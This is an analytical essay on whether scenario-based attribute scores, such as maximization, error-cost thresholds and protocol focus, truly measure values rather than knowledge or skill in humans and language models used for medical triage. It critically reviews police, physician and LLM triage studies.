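GPT-4o-mini's jump need not be a contradiction. A person can think that pushing the stranger is permissible and still advise against it, just as she can think it permissible to risk her own life without recommending it. A strict utilitarian can't accept this distinction, since she thinks the best act is always required. The two questions may therefore measure different things. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o-mini may favor the word "yes", since it kept giving that answer to the lever question even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

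In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed details that could matter morally in 302 dilemmas where one option breaks a rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decider, such as family. To reduce the effect of wording, they used three question formats and both orders of the options, and repeated each combination ten times.

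Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Mentioning the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. It had the smallest effect on the 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, at 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for suffering and 12.2 for close relationships. Models that broke rules more often in the original dilemmas shifted by about as much as the others, so the new details mostly raised the models' average scores and left their relative positions much the same.

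But the three shifts do not all make a model more utilitarian. A model that breaks the law to save the greatest number of people has moved towards utilitarianism. If it breaks the law for the user's family but not for strangers, it has become less strict about rules but has moved away from impartial beneficence. An engineer who measured utilitarianism by rule-breaking would count both changes as the same.

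Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas without changing its answers where they do. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the dilemmas and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the benefits were explicit (0.52 compared with 0.40). With only 20 dilemmas, that difference could easily be chance, so it is a weak reason to prefer OpenHermes. The results suggest only that GPT-4o-mini's better agreement on the original dilemmas does not guarantee that it will respond as people do when a dilemma changes, for example when a patient is the decider's sister.

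## Maximization: seeking the best option or the largest total

A utilitarian tries to maximize total well-being. Psychologists use "maximizer" differently, to mean someone who keeps looking for the best option when other people would settle for one that is good enough, even if the choice is only between phone plans. In decision theory, a maximizer picks the option with the highest expected value, given what she knows.

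*'Let's be careful out there'* (Tejeiro, Alison and colleagues, 2023) traces the psychological meaning of maximization to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1957 that people's mental limits usually force them to "satisfice", or accept an option that is good enough. In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues proposed a personality trait based on this idea, with maximizing at one end of a single scale and satisficing at the other.

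### Three medics with the same choice

Suppose three medics, Nora, Omar and Petra, each face the same situation. A friend of the medic is wounded in one vehicle, and two strangers are wounded in another. The medic has time to treat people in only one vehicle, and anyone left untreated will die. With treatment, the friend has a 0.8 chance of survival. Each stranger has a chance of 0.9 if neither has internal injuries and 0.3 if both do. These two possibilities are equally likely, so each stranger's chance averages 0.6. An examination would show whether the strangers have internal injuries, but the delay would lower everyone's chance by 0.2.

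Nora is a maximizer in Schwartz's sense. Whichever vehicle she chooses now, the other has a 50% chance of being better. She won't settle for that, so she keeps assessing. Omar maximizes expected value and counts his friend's life as worth two strangers' lives. Petra maximizes the expected number of survivors.

| Plan | Expected survivors | Expected value to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the friend now | 0.8 | 1.6 |
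| Treat the two strangers now | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Examine the strangers, then choose | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Omar treats his friend and Petra leaves hers to save the strangers, but they follow the same rule for dealing with uncertainty and differ only in what they count. Nora's examination guarantees that she will choose the better vehicle, but the delay makes even that choice worth less, on average, than acting at once.

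Omar and Petra would also examine the strangers if it cost less. If the delay lowers every chance by a small amount d, examining first gives Petra

½ × 2(0.9 − d) + ½ × (0.8 − d) = 1.3 − 1.5d

expected survivors, which beats 1.2 when d is below about 0.07. The same calculation for Omar gives 1.7 − 2d, which beats 1.6 when d is below 0.05. With a shorter delay than that, all three medics would examine the strangers, and a probe could not tell them apart.

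### What maximizing questionnaires measure

Psychologists disagree about what Schwartz's maximization trait includes. The Maximization Inventory (Turner and colleagues, 2012) has 34 items: 12 on searching through alternatives, 10 on satisficing, and 12 on how hard people find decisions, such as "I am usually worried about making a wrong decision". The MTS-7 (Dalal and colleagues, 2015) has seven items, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it ...", and leaves out difficulty. Other researchers have added high standards, regret and an unwillingness to lower one's standards.

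High standards, searching for options and difficulty deciding need not go together. Someone who knows exactly what she wants may have very high standards and decide quickly, while an indecisive person may agonize over two options even though either would be good enough. If a questionnaire adds the scores for all three together, these two people could get the same total.

Cheek and Schwartz proposed in 2016 that maximizing has two components, the goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching through alternatives. Tejeiro and colleagues cite them for the view that decision difficulty may be a cause of maximizing, and cite Cheek and Goebel (2020) for the view that it may be a result. On either view, difficulty would be a correlate of maximizing, not part of its definition. Leaving it out of the definition seems right, because a scale that includes difficulty cannot fairly test whether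 maximizers find decisions difficult.

The trait may also vary by domain. Tejeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhu, Wang and Xie, which found that people maximize more in domains they value more. If all medics care more about patients than about phones, they might all search harder in triage and still rank in the same order on maximization. But if one medic cares mostly about her patients and another mostly about his record collection, their ranking could reverse between work and home.

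### Senior police officers and least-worst decisions

Most research on maximizers concerns consumer goods, but Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020), in *Police Perfection*, tested 96 senior British police officers on what they call least-worst decisions, in which every option could end badly. They used the Least-worst Uncertain Choice Inventory for Emergency Responses (LUCIFER), whose scenarios come from interviews with police officers and soldiers.

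Officers listened to a recorded briefing with background noise and indicated when they were ready to decide. They then chose between an "approach" option, meant to improve the situation, and an "avoidance" option, meant to prevent further harm by withdrawing. A second recording tested their commitment or continued the story, and they chose again. Each officer made ten decisions across five scenarios. The software recorded how long officers took to understand the situation, choose and commit, and officers rated the difficulty of each scenario.

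Shortland and colleagues expected maximizers to find the decisions harder, take longer over them and avoid them more. Only the first prediction held in the full sample. Scores on the 34-item inventory correlated 0.25 with perceived difficulty, accounting for about 6% of its variance. After adjustment for age, experience and other factors, officers who scored one standard deviation higher on maximization rated the decisions about 1.2 points harder, on a measure with a standard deviation of 3.4.

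This result may be partly circular, since about a third of the inventory covers how hard people find decisions. If its three parts vary equally and independently, and only the difficulty part is related to the ratings, a correlation of 0.43 for that part would produce the overall figure (0.43 / √3 ≈ 0.25). The study might then show only that people who usually find decisions hard also found these ones hard. Maximization also correlated more strongly with need for closure (0.34) than with the difficulty ratings. This is odd if the score mainly reflects a willingness to keep searching, but less so if it reflects discomfort with uncertainty.

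The lack of a link with speed is also weak evidence. Scoring one standard deviation higher on maximization was associated with an estimated delay of 1.2 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 seconds faster to 3.6 seconds slower. Officers took about 14 seconds on average, so those scoring one standard deviation higher could still have been about a quarter slower.

Maximizers again found the decisions harder among the 56 officers who had never served in the military, but there was no clear link among the 40 who had. The difference between the two slopes is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Among the officers who had served, maximization predicted a lower score for approach and avoidance. Shortland and colleagues interpret this as less avoidance, but under their scoring rule a low score means more avoidance.

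Three of the scenarios were about policing and two were military, so Shortland and colleagues could have tested directly whether maximization works the same way in both domains. The military scenarios are a second specific domain, although the researchers describe them as "domain-general". The researchers adjusted for scenario type in their statistical models but did not test whether maximization had a different effect in each type. They did not report whether the officers who struggled most with the police scenarios also struggled most with the military ones.

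### Spanish police students who could act or wait

Tejeiro and colleagues gave the seven-item scale to 420 students at a college of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces. In one of three written vignettes, an officer has orders to stay at a checkpoint, and a caller reports shouting at a shopping centre five minutes away. The officer can go or wait. Students who choose to wait learn that the noise may be young football fans with firecrackers, and later that people are running around and there may be a fire. The other vignettes concern a young person who has fallen into a rough sea and a possible case of domestic violence behind a half-open door.

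Students with higher maximization scores acted later, by 0.020 of a stage per point on the scale (standard error 0.008). Each stage lasted about half a minute. One standard deviation of maximization, about 4 points, corresponded to a delay of 0.08 of a stage, and the full 27-point gap between the lowest and highest scorers to only about half a stage. Maximization had no clear effect on difficulty or confidence.

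| | British officers | Spanish students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 96 | 420 |
| Maximization scale | 34 items, 12 about difficulty | 7 items, none about difficulty |
| Did maximizers find decisions harder? | Yes | No clear link |
| Did maximizers take longer? | No clear link | Yes, slightly |

The questionnaire with many items about difficulty predicted difficulty, and the one that asks about waiting for the best option predicted waiting. If the two scales measure different things, the results do not conflict, and combining them as evidence about one trait would be a jingle fallacy. The studies also measured delay differently, since the British team timed how long officers hesitated, while the Spanish students had to deliberately select "wait". Experience may matter too, as the British officers had served for about 17 years on average. Giving both questionnaires and both sets of scenarios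 to the same people would help separate these explanations.

Students in these vignettes might have waited to find the best option, to obey the order to stay at the checkpoint, or to avoid drowning. Three experienced officers judged that students had acted too early in about 69% of cases, so waiting was often the better decision, and some students may have waited because they had better judgement.

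The results for soldiers seem closer to those for the Spanish students. Shortland and colleagues cite their companion study, *Military maximizers* (2020), as evidence that maximization affects soldiers' decisions, and Tejeiro and colleagues cite it for a link with procrastination. Together, the three studies give some reason to think maximizing matters in emergencies, but they don't establish that the same disposition makes people struggle to choose a phone plan.

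### Maximization in DARPA's programme

DARPA's 2025 call for research on attributes gives "maximizing vs satisficing" as an example and cites the British police study. DARPA wants attributes that predict "what choice decision-makers ultimately make". The police study is weak evidence that maximization does this, because in the full sample maximization had no clear link with whether officers chose approach or avoidance. At most, it predicted how hard they found the choice.

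In the Moment had already used the attribute in a small evaluation by Cohn and colleagues. The documentation for Kitware's *ALIGN System* shows how to run a model on the scenarios with the target "maximization_high". Neither the evaluation's write-up nor the documentation explains which answers count as high. Shortland, who led the British police study, is one of Cohn's co-authors, so the team probably meant Schwartz's trait. But someone who reads only the target's name could reasonably take it to mean saving as many people as possible.

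A different definition could change a system's decision. In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the definition of an attribute and some scored examples, and had it rate each option from 0 to 100. The software then picked the option whose rating was closest to the target. Suppose an engineer uses this method for the choice between the friend and the strangers, with a target of 100 for "maximization". If the definition is about searching for the best option, examining the strangers should get the highest rating, and the system will act like Nora. If it is about saving the most lives, the system will act like Petra. If it is about expected value, the choice would depend on how much weight the engineer gave the friend's life.

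The programme has a separate attribute, volume of life, for Petra's motive, but its name can also mislead. Adams and colleagues call it "value of life". *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, an earlier Soar Technology paper by Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, has an attribute called "value" that means almost the opposite. People who score high on it give some lives priority over others, for example because they know the patient. Omar would score high on "value", and Petra on "value of life".

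Phillips and colleagues also call triage "an exercise in satisficing", because medics never have complete information or enough resources. If so, Schwartz's trait may have little effect on triage, since every competent medic has to stop searching early. The trait could still affect how early they stop. In Phillips and colleagues' scenarios, each examination of a casualty used up 30 seconds, so researchers could count how many casualties a medic examined before treating anyone. That count would measure search better than McVay and colleagues' "search or stay" attribute, which concerns looking for more casualties. A medic might do that to save more people rather than to find a better option.

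### Inferences the evidence does not support

A high score on a maximizing questionnaire is no evidence that a medic will try to save the most lives. In the Spanish results, students who said they would always protect a civilian's life, whatever the consequences, acted about a quarter of a stage earlier, whereas maximizers acted later. Protecting a civilian is not the same as maximizing the number of survivors, but the result suggests that concern for life and the search for the best option can have opposite effects on when people act.

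There is slightly more reason to expect maximizers to choose the option with the highest expected value. Tejeiro and colleagues cite research in which maximizers relied more on normative principles and less on intuition. But following such principles on a questionnaire or puzzle is different from knowing when to stop looking, and the information from Nora's examination is not worth what it takes to get it. It is no safer to infer that a decision-maker who calculates expected value is a maximizer. The language models that calculate expected payoffs in token bets may not search patiently when information is missing, and they could apply the same calculation while counting a friend's life double.

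Shortland and colleagues cautiously suggest that maximizers may be less suited to roles that require least-worst decisions under high uncertainty. Their results give little support for this, because a person can find a decision hard and still make it well. In the Spanish vignettes, most students acted too early, so a tendency to wait would often have helped.

Researchers could separate the three kinds of maximizer by changing the original case. If the friend becomes a third stranger, Omar should switch to the two strangers, while Nora should still want to examine them. If the medic already knows that each stranger's chance is exactly 0.6, Nora has nothing left to find out and must choose on other grounds. Researchers could also increase the delay until she stops examining, and compare that delay with the longest one the information would justify. For a house buyer, they could compare the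 highest fee she would pay for a survey with what the survey is worth to her. If the medics who over-search in triage also overpay for surveys, that would be some evidence that the psychologist's sense of maximization applies in both domains.

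## When clinical knowledge is mistaken for a value

A medic who keeps examining casualties may be holding out for the best option, or she may be unable to tell from one examination who is badly hurt. A researcher could not tell which by counting her examinations. DARPA's definition of an attribute excludes competence and expertise, but two of its examples, how much information experts need and how they handle uncertainty, depend partly on competence. An experienced surgeon may need less information because she recognizes the injury sooner.

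A medic's choice in an expert scenario depends on a belief, a skill and a value. The belief is how likely the patient is to need treatment and benefit from it. The skill is how well the medic can tell patients who need treatment from those who do not. The value is how bad she considers each kind of mistake. Engineers want attribute scores to reflect only the value, but a probe records only the resulting choice.

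### The threshold rule

The rule for admitting patients with chest pain, p > 1 / (1 + R), extends to any treatment. Let C_fp be the cost of treating someone who does not need it (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of missing someone who does (a false negative). Then R is C_fn / C_fp, and a medic should treat when

probability of need > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 0.1.

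*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing such thresholds to medicine in 1975, and notes that they vary with the weight each clinician gives to risks and benefits. They also vary with the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, but want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

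The costs themselves depend on beliefs. In the version of the rule in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, the cost of a missed case is the net benefit that treatment would have brought, and the cost of needless treatment is its net harm. Suppose two surgeons consider every death equally bad, and both think that an operation kills 5% of the patients who do not need it. One believes that it saves 45% of those who do need it, and the other believes that it saves 20%. Their thresholds are

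0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1 and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2

Two surgeons may disagree only about how well an operation works. The one who thinks it works less well will operate less often, and a researcher could easily record this as a difference in values.

The probability of a condition and the harm from delaying treatment can also change together, a case that *The threshold model revisited* covers separately. Very low blood pressure, for example, makes internal bleeding more likely and waiting more dangerous. A medic may therefore be right to use a lower threshold for a casualty with this sign than for others, without valuing that casualty's life more.

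### Two medics with the same values

In this invented example, Ruth and Sam both consider failing to evacuate a patient who needs surgery nine times as bad as evacuating one who does not, so they evacuate anyone with more than a 10% chance of needing surgery. Each sorts patients into those who look serious and those who look well. Ruth puts 95% of the patients who need surgery into the serious group, along with 5% of those who do not. Sam is less skilled, and puts 60% of those who need surgery and 40% of those who do not into that group. Both know how reliable their own judgement is.

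They work first at a battlefield aid post, where 200 of every 1,000 patients need surgery, and later at a walk-in clinic, where 40 of every 1,000 do.

| | Chance of need if the patient looks serious | Chance of need if the patient looks well | Patients evacuated | Missed cases | Needless evacuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, aid post | 83% | 1.3% | Those who look serious | 10 | 40 |
| Sam, aid post | 27% | 14% | Everyone | 0 | 800 |
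| Ruth, clinic | 44% | 0.2% | Those who look serious | 2 | 48 |
| Sam, clinic | 5.9% | 2.7% | Nobody | 40 | 0 |

Sam looks extremely cautious at the aid post and reckless at the clinic. A researcher who assumed that he was as skilled as Ruth would infer from his choices at the aid post that he considers a missed case more than 76 times as bad as a needless evacuation, and from his choices at the clinic that he considers it less than 1.3 times as bad. The true figure is 9 in both places. His apparent disposition reverses only because fewer of the clinic's patients are seriously ill.

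The result also depends on how well Sam knows his own limits. If he wrongly thought he was as good as Ruth, he would evacuate only the patients who look serious to him. At the aid post, he would miss 80 of the 200 people who need surgery, and might seem to care little about missed cases.

### Doctors' skill and doctors' thresholds

Real doctors seem to differ in both skill and values. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays and were assigned patients almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they should have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Less skilled radiologists also used lower thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia,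 which makes sense if they are less sure of their judgement and consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) used signal detection theory to separate skill from caution. In this theory, a physician perceives each patient's injuries as a point on a scale from minor to severe. Patients who need a trauma centre form one bell-shaped curve on this scale, and those who do not form another. Sensitivity, which represents skill, is the distance between the two curves. The threshold, which reflects caution, is the point above which the physician transfers a patient.

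Let the hit rate be the share of severely injured patients whom the physician transfers, and the false alarm rate the share of patients with minor injuries whom the physician transfers. Then

sensitivity = ln [hit rate / (1 − hit rate)] − ln [false alarm rate / (1 − false alarm rate)]

threshold = −ln [false alarm rate / (1 − false alarm rate)]

In the study, 168 emergency physicians from US hospitals that were not major trauma centres responded to 30 written cases. Half of the patients met the American College of Surgeons' guidelines for transfer. The average sensitivity was 0.77 and the average threshold was 1.45, in units of roughly one standard deviation of the curves. If the curves are normal, these averages correspond to transferring about 25% of the severely injured patients and 7% of the others. Most physicians were therefore reluctant to transfer patients, and many also distinguished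 poorly between those who met the guidelines and those who did not.

Some physicians had high thresholds for transfer but were good at recognizing which patients needed it. Others had low sensitivity and compensated by being more willing to transfer everyone, as Sam does at the aid post. Mohan and colleagues point out that the two groups need different help. Persuading the second group to transfer more patients could overload the trauma centres, while training in recognizing injuries might help them.

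However, the sensitivity score does not measure skill alone. In about half of the cases counted as missed transfers, the physician had recognized that the patient needed a trauma centre but wanted a scan first, a delay the guidelines advise against. Such a physician might not know this advice, or might know it and still want to be certain. The threshold score does not measure attitudes alone either. Physicians' comments did reveal attitudes, including resentment of guidelines and a dislike of giving up control of their patients. But physicians whose hospitals had ties to a trauma centre also had lower thresholds, which could reflect hospital policy or the loss of income when a patient leaves.

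A newer study, *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026), compared physicians' scores in an online emergency department with records of their practice. In the simulation, patients' vital signs changed every ten seconds and untreated patients could die. Forty-five physicians used it, and 38 of them had practice records available. In the simulation, they transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. In practice, the median physician saw 9 severely injured patients a year and transferred 2.

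Despite these figures, the physicians may have worried about missed cases as much at work as in the simulation. Half of the injured patients in the simulation had severe injuries, compared with about 1.5% in practice. Even physicians who always weigh missed cases against unnecessary transfers in the same way should transfer a smaller share of patients when severe injuries are rare, because a warning sign is then more likely to be a false alarm.

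Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, sensitivity in the simulation correlated 0.46 with sensitivity in practice. There was no such correlation among those who saw fewer. Across the whole group, thresholds in the simulation correlated only 0.22 with thresholds in practice (95% CI −0.12 to 0.51), though a moderate correlation remains possible. Even physicians with unchanging values might rank differently by threshold in the two settings, because how far they should raise their thresholds when severe injuries are rare depends on their skill. But the results give no good reason to treat a threshold measured in a simulation as a stable value that also guides a physician's decisions in practice.

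The threshold score is also easy to misread. Mohan and colleagues describe the simulation's median of 0.47 as a tendency to transfer too many patients, although by their own convention a positive score means reluctance to transfer. Their description fits the errors better than their convention does. A physician makes both kinds of error at the same rate when the threshold is half the sensitivity, which in this case is a threshold of 0.95. At 0.47, the false alarm rate is higher than the miss rate.

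### Knowing which answer sounds right

Employers often use situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask applicants to choose a response. These tests closely resemble the probes in attribute research, and psychologists disagree about what the tests measure. Krumm and colleagues (2015), in *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, removed the descriptions of the problems and left only the possible responses. For 43% to 71% of the questions, depending on the study, this made no significant difference to how well people did.

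Lievens and Motowidlo (2016) argue that situational judgement tests largely measure general knowledge about which kinds of behaviour work well. A person may know that employers prefer conscientious answers without being conscientious. A medic could choose the "high fairness" option because she knows that hospitals approve of it, and her choice would reveal little about how she would treat a friend on a busy night.

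Researchers could run the same check on triage probes. In the ambulance scenario, they could remove the story and leave only the options of transporting the robber or unloading the robber to take the clerk. If medics answered as they do with the full story, the details about the patients' injuries and the ambulance's size would have little effect on their scores. The result would not show whether the medics were expressing a belief about who deserves care or giving the answer they thought sounded right. To find out, researchers could ask some medics what they would do and others what their supervisor would want them to do.

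### When a language model under-triages

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* examines whether unsafe triage by language models comes from poor medical knowledge or from how the models weigh errors. It reanalyses cases from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI consumer service, did not send patients to an emergency department in more than half of clear emergencies. The service told some patients with impending respiratory failure or a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

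The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should seek it. They then repeated the second question, stating how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, from 100 times as bad to one hundredth as bad. Sun and colleagues had compared danger ratings with choices in a similar way, but without stating how bad each error was.

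The main analysis covered 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. Plotting emergencies caught against needless referrals at every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen other case, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four leading configurations had areas between 0.95 and 0.99, which means they could tell emergencies from other cases very well.

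Their choices still differed widely. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients. Without instructions about how bad each kind of error was, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals, when the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

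The researchers conclude that the tool's failures came largely from its decision policy rather than a lack of medical knowledge. This seems right, but the policy was probably more than a preference for avoiding needless visits. Lowering a model's threshold only moves it along its trade-off curve, so catching more emergencies usually means more needless referrals. If scores for emergencies and for other patients follow bell curves with equal spread, an area under the trade-off curve of 0.95 implies that a model could catch about 85% of emergencies while needlessly referring 10% of other patients. ChatGPT Health caught 48%, and most of that gap must have a cause other than its threshold.

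The paper acknowledges a gap of this kind and suggests that the tool may not have weighed errors consistently. The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. When the researchers stated the costs, they also told the model to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. This instruction might have improved GPT-5-mini's choices even if it still weighed the two errors the same way as before. The version with equal costs helps check this because it gives the same instruction without favouring either error.

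In a larger set of 1,248 cases, which counted patients with less clear-cut needs as emergencies, the areas for the same four configurations fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The researchers also used this set to estimate the cost ratio that best explained each model's choices when the prompt stated no costs. All the ratios favoured avoiding missed emergencies, but by very different amounts, and they changed with the level of reasoning.

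These ratios are not pure measures of values either, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability of needing emergency care to a group of patients, half of whom actually need it, and refers everyone at or above 20%. That threshold implies that a missed emergency is four times as bad as a needless visit. But because these patients' real risk is 50%, the decision to refer them at that threshold in effect weights the two errors equally. A hospital that wanted a ratio of four would have to correct the probabilities or, as the paper suggests, choose the threshold by checking the model's decisions against cases its own doctors had reviewed.

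Steering with a stated ratio worked well for GPT and DeepSeek models when they could reason first. Without reasoning, the smallest models hardly responded to steering. The Claude models moved in the right direction, but by less than the prompt specified. A researcher who steered all these models towards "high risk aversion" could therefore get different choices from models that understood the patients equally well.

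### Protocol focus

A medic may score high on Hu and colleagues' protocol focus attribute because she respects rules or because she does not know when exceptions apply. Under mass casualty protocols, for example, responders usually open the airway of anyone who is not breathing and move on if breathing does not start. Lightning strikes are an exception, because victims who have stopped breathing may recover if someone breathes for them promptly, while most of those still breathing will survive anyway. A responder who passes over lightning victims who are not breathing may believe strongly in protocols or may never have learned about this exception.

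The prompt for low protocol focus adds to the problem by allowing the model to break a rule if it judges that the rule "was not meant to apply" or that following it would lead to a worse outcome. Either judgement requires medical knowledge. A model with no knowledge of lightning would have no reason to make an exception, however low its protocol focus. Conversely, an expert with great respect for the protocol might treat the people who had stopped breathing because she knew it was never intended for lightning.

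Researchers could write two versions of the probe, only one of which explains the exception. Suppose 70 of 100 medics follow the protocol without the explanation, and 20 of another 100 follow it with the explanation. Respect for rules would then explain the choices of about 20 medics in each group, and about 50 in the first group probably followed the protocol because they did not know about the exception or did not think of it. A single score of 70% would greatly overstate how much medics care about rules.

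The same number can be treated as a skill in one study and an attribute in another. In their 2012 study, Mohan and colleagues used a sensitivity score to measure how closely a physician's transfers followed the surgeons' guidelines. They interpreted it mainly as an ability to recognize the right patients, but a researcher studying protocol focus could interpret it as respect for guidelines. About three quarters of the physicians were certified through a trauma care course that teaches the guidelines, so some low scorers presumably knew the rule and disagreed with it.

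Three of the model configurations that Hu and colleagues tested got a perfect score for high protocol focus. The dataset has only three scenarios for this attribute, and a model can probably succeed by choosing whichever option follows the rule. A perfect score would then show that the model can follow an instruction to obey rules, but not whether it can identify when following a rule is dangerous.

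### Injury scores in the In the Moment scenarios

After an evaluation with 32 military and civilian clinicians, Cohn and colleagues concluded that participants often lacked the clarity to apply their decision strategies with confidence. Two medics who both want to save the most people can choose different patients if they disagree about who is likely to survive. For the next study, the team added TRISS scores, which estimate the severity of a patient's injuries. They wanted to draw participants' attention to the relevant trade-off without telling them how to resolve it.

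This change was sensible because it gives every medic the same estimate, which should remove some of the differences in belief. The team also shortened each scenario to six probes and tried a new way of estimating distributions from few answers, so the study cannot show how much the injury scores contributed. Researchers could test this by showing the scores to a randomly chosen half of the medics. If answers to the volume of life probes varied less in that half, some of the variation in the other half probably came from medical judgement.

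Severity, however, differs from the benefit of treatment. Suppose one casualty has a 90% chance of survival with treatment and 85% without it, while another has a 50% chance with treatment and 10% without. Treating the first adds 0.05 expected survivors, and treating the second adds 0.4. A medic who wants to save the most people but knows only that the first casualty is less badly hurt might treat that casualty, and would save fewer people on average. A score based on vital signs also reveals little about how well someone will walk or see afterwards, so medics have to guess at most of what matters for the quality of life attribute.

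### Separating knowledge from values

The most direct remedy is to state the prognosis in the probe, including each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment and their likely condition if they survive. Cohn and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by adding simplified trade-off questions, which they use to interpret answers to the more realistic scenarios.

Even when participants receive the same information, they may understand it differently. Currie and Macleod (2018) found that physicians differ in how they use the same information about a patient's condition, and that patients do better when their doctor's decisions respond more strongly to it. An experienced medic may doubt a reassuring injury score because she knows that young people can keep a normal blood pressure until shortly before they collapse. A novice might trust the score. The two could then choose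 different patients even if their values were identical. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking participants to restate the prognosis in their own words and to say whether they believed it.

Another approach is to measure beliefs before choices. Participants estimate each patient's chance of needing treatment, and researchers work out which threshold best explains their decisions. This is easier with a language model than with a medic, because the model can answer the two questions in separate conversations, while a medic may adjust her choice to fit the estimate she has just given. To avoid this, researchers could ask her for estimates on one set of patients and choices on a closely matched set. She may also find it hard to put a number on her belief. *How do physicians decide to treat* points out that physicians often assess both the likelihood of disease and the balance of benefit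 and harm intuitively. There is still no agreed method for finding a clinician's threshold.

Questions with a known answer help measure skill, especially if they use realistic patients. A quiz on drug names would not show whether a medic can recognize internal bleeding. The main difficulty is that many cases are needed. Suppose a physician sees 15 patients with severe injuries and 15 with minor ones, and transfers 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. By the formulas above, the sensitivity is 2.8 with a standard error of about 0.9, and the threshold is 1.4 with a standard error of about 0.6. These estimates are precise enough to compare large groups, but too rough to align a model with one physician.

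If experts score much higher than novices on volume of life, medical knowledge rather than values may explain the difference. Training could also explain part of the clustering in Cohn and colleagues' first study, where ten participants, including both medical professionals and laypeople, formed clusters with distinct decision styles. But doctors may also have different values from laypeople, because of who chooses the profession or what the work teaches them. Job titles and certificates are also poor measures of skill. In the 2012 trauma study, neither certification nor years of experience predicted sensitivity.

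Testing the same people before and after training would be more informative. If a short course on controlling bleeding changed medics' scores on moral desert, and the course didn't discuss who deserves treatment, the probes would be measuring something other than beliefs about desert. A change in volume of life scores would be harder to interpret, because the medics might have always wanted to save the most people and only learned how from the course.

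Everyday dilemmas also require knowledge, though researchers seldom test for it. A father who gives his two children equal help with homework may believe in equal treatment, or he may not have noticed that one of them is struggling. Someone who refuses to lend a cousin money may be cautious, or may see more clearly than the rest of the family that the cousin's business is failing. A medic who is very good at recognizing shock could still be very bad at noticing when a friend is in trouble. Her choices at work and at home would then have little in common, even if she cared equally about noticing both.

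## Whether scenario scores predict conduct, trust and delegation

A medic's answers to test scenarios depend on what she knows as well as what she values, so researchers need to check her score against something outside the test. They could check whether medics who score high on an attribute also act on it with real patients. DARPA's programme has relied more on whether medics trust a decision-maker whose scores resemble their own. If a score fails both checks in triage, there is little reason to expect it to predict conduct or trust in disaster response or family decisions.

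### Written trauma cases and real transfers

*Validating a vignette-based instrument to study physician decision making in trauma triage* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2014) compared emergency physicians' answers on a test with medical records from their practice. In the test, physicians read written cases and decided which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre. When 32 emergency physicians took it twice, they made similar decisions both times (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Measures of internal consistency ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. As expected, trauma surgeons and emergency physicians also performed differently. The surgeons failed to transfer 13% of the severely injured patients, an error called undertriage, compared with 70% for emergency physicians.

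But the scenario answers of another 28 emergency physicians did not predict their practice. The correlation between the two was −0.17 for undertriage and −0.03 for overtriage (transferring patients with minor injuries).

With only 28 physicians, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide, about −0.51 to 0.22 for undertriage and −0.40 to 0.35 for overtriage. The records may also be a noisy measure, because many emergency physicians see few severe injuries. Suppose that each had treated nine such patients, that true undertriage rates averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the written test had a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.39, well above the interval for undertriage, and one of 0.3 would appear as 0.19, just inside it. On these assumptions, the study is good evidence against a strong link but not against a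 weak one.

The difference between surgeons and emergency physicians cannot replace this comparison. A short quiz about engines might separate mechanics from everyone else without showing which mechanic is best. Similarly, a triage probe that separates experts from novices may be no use for aligning a model with one particular expert.

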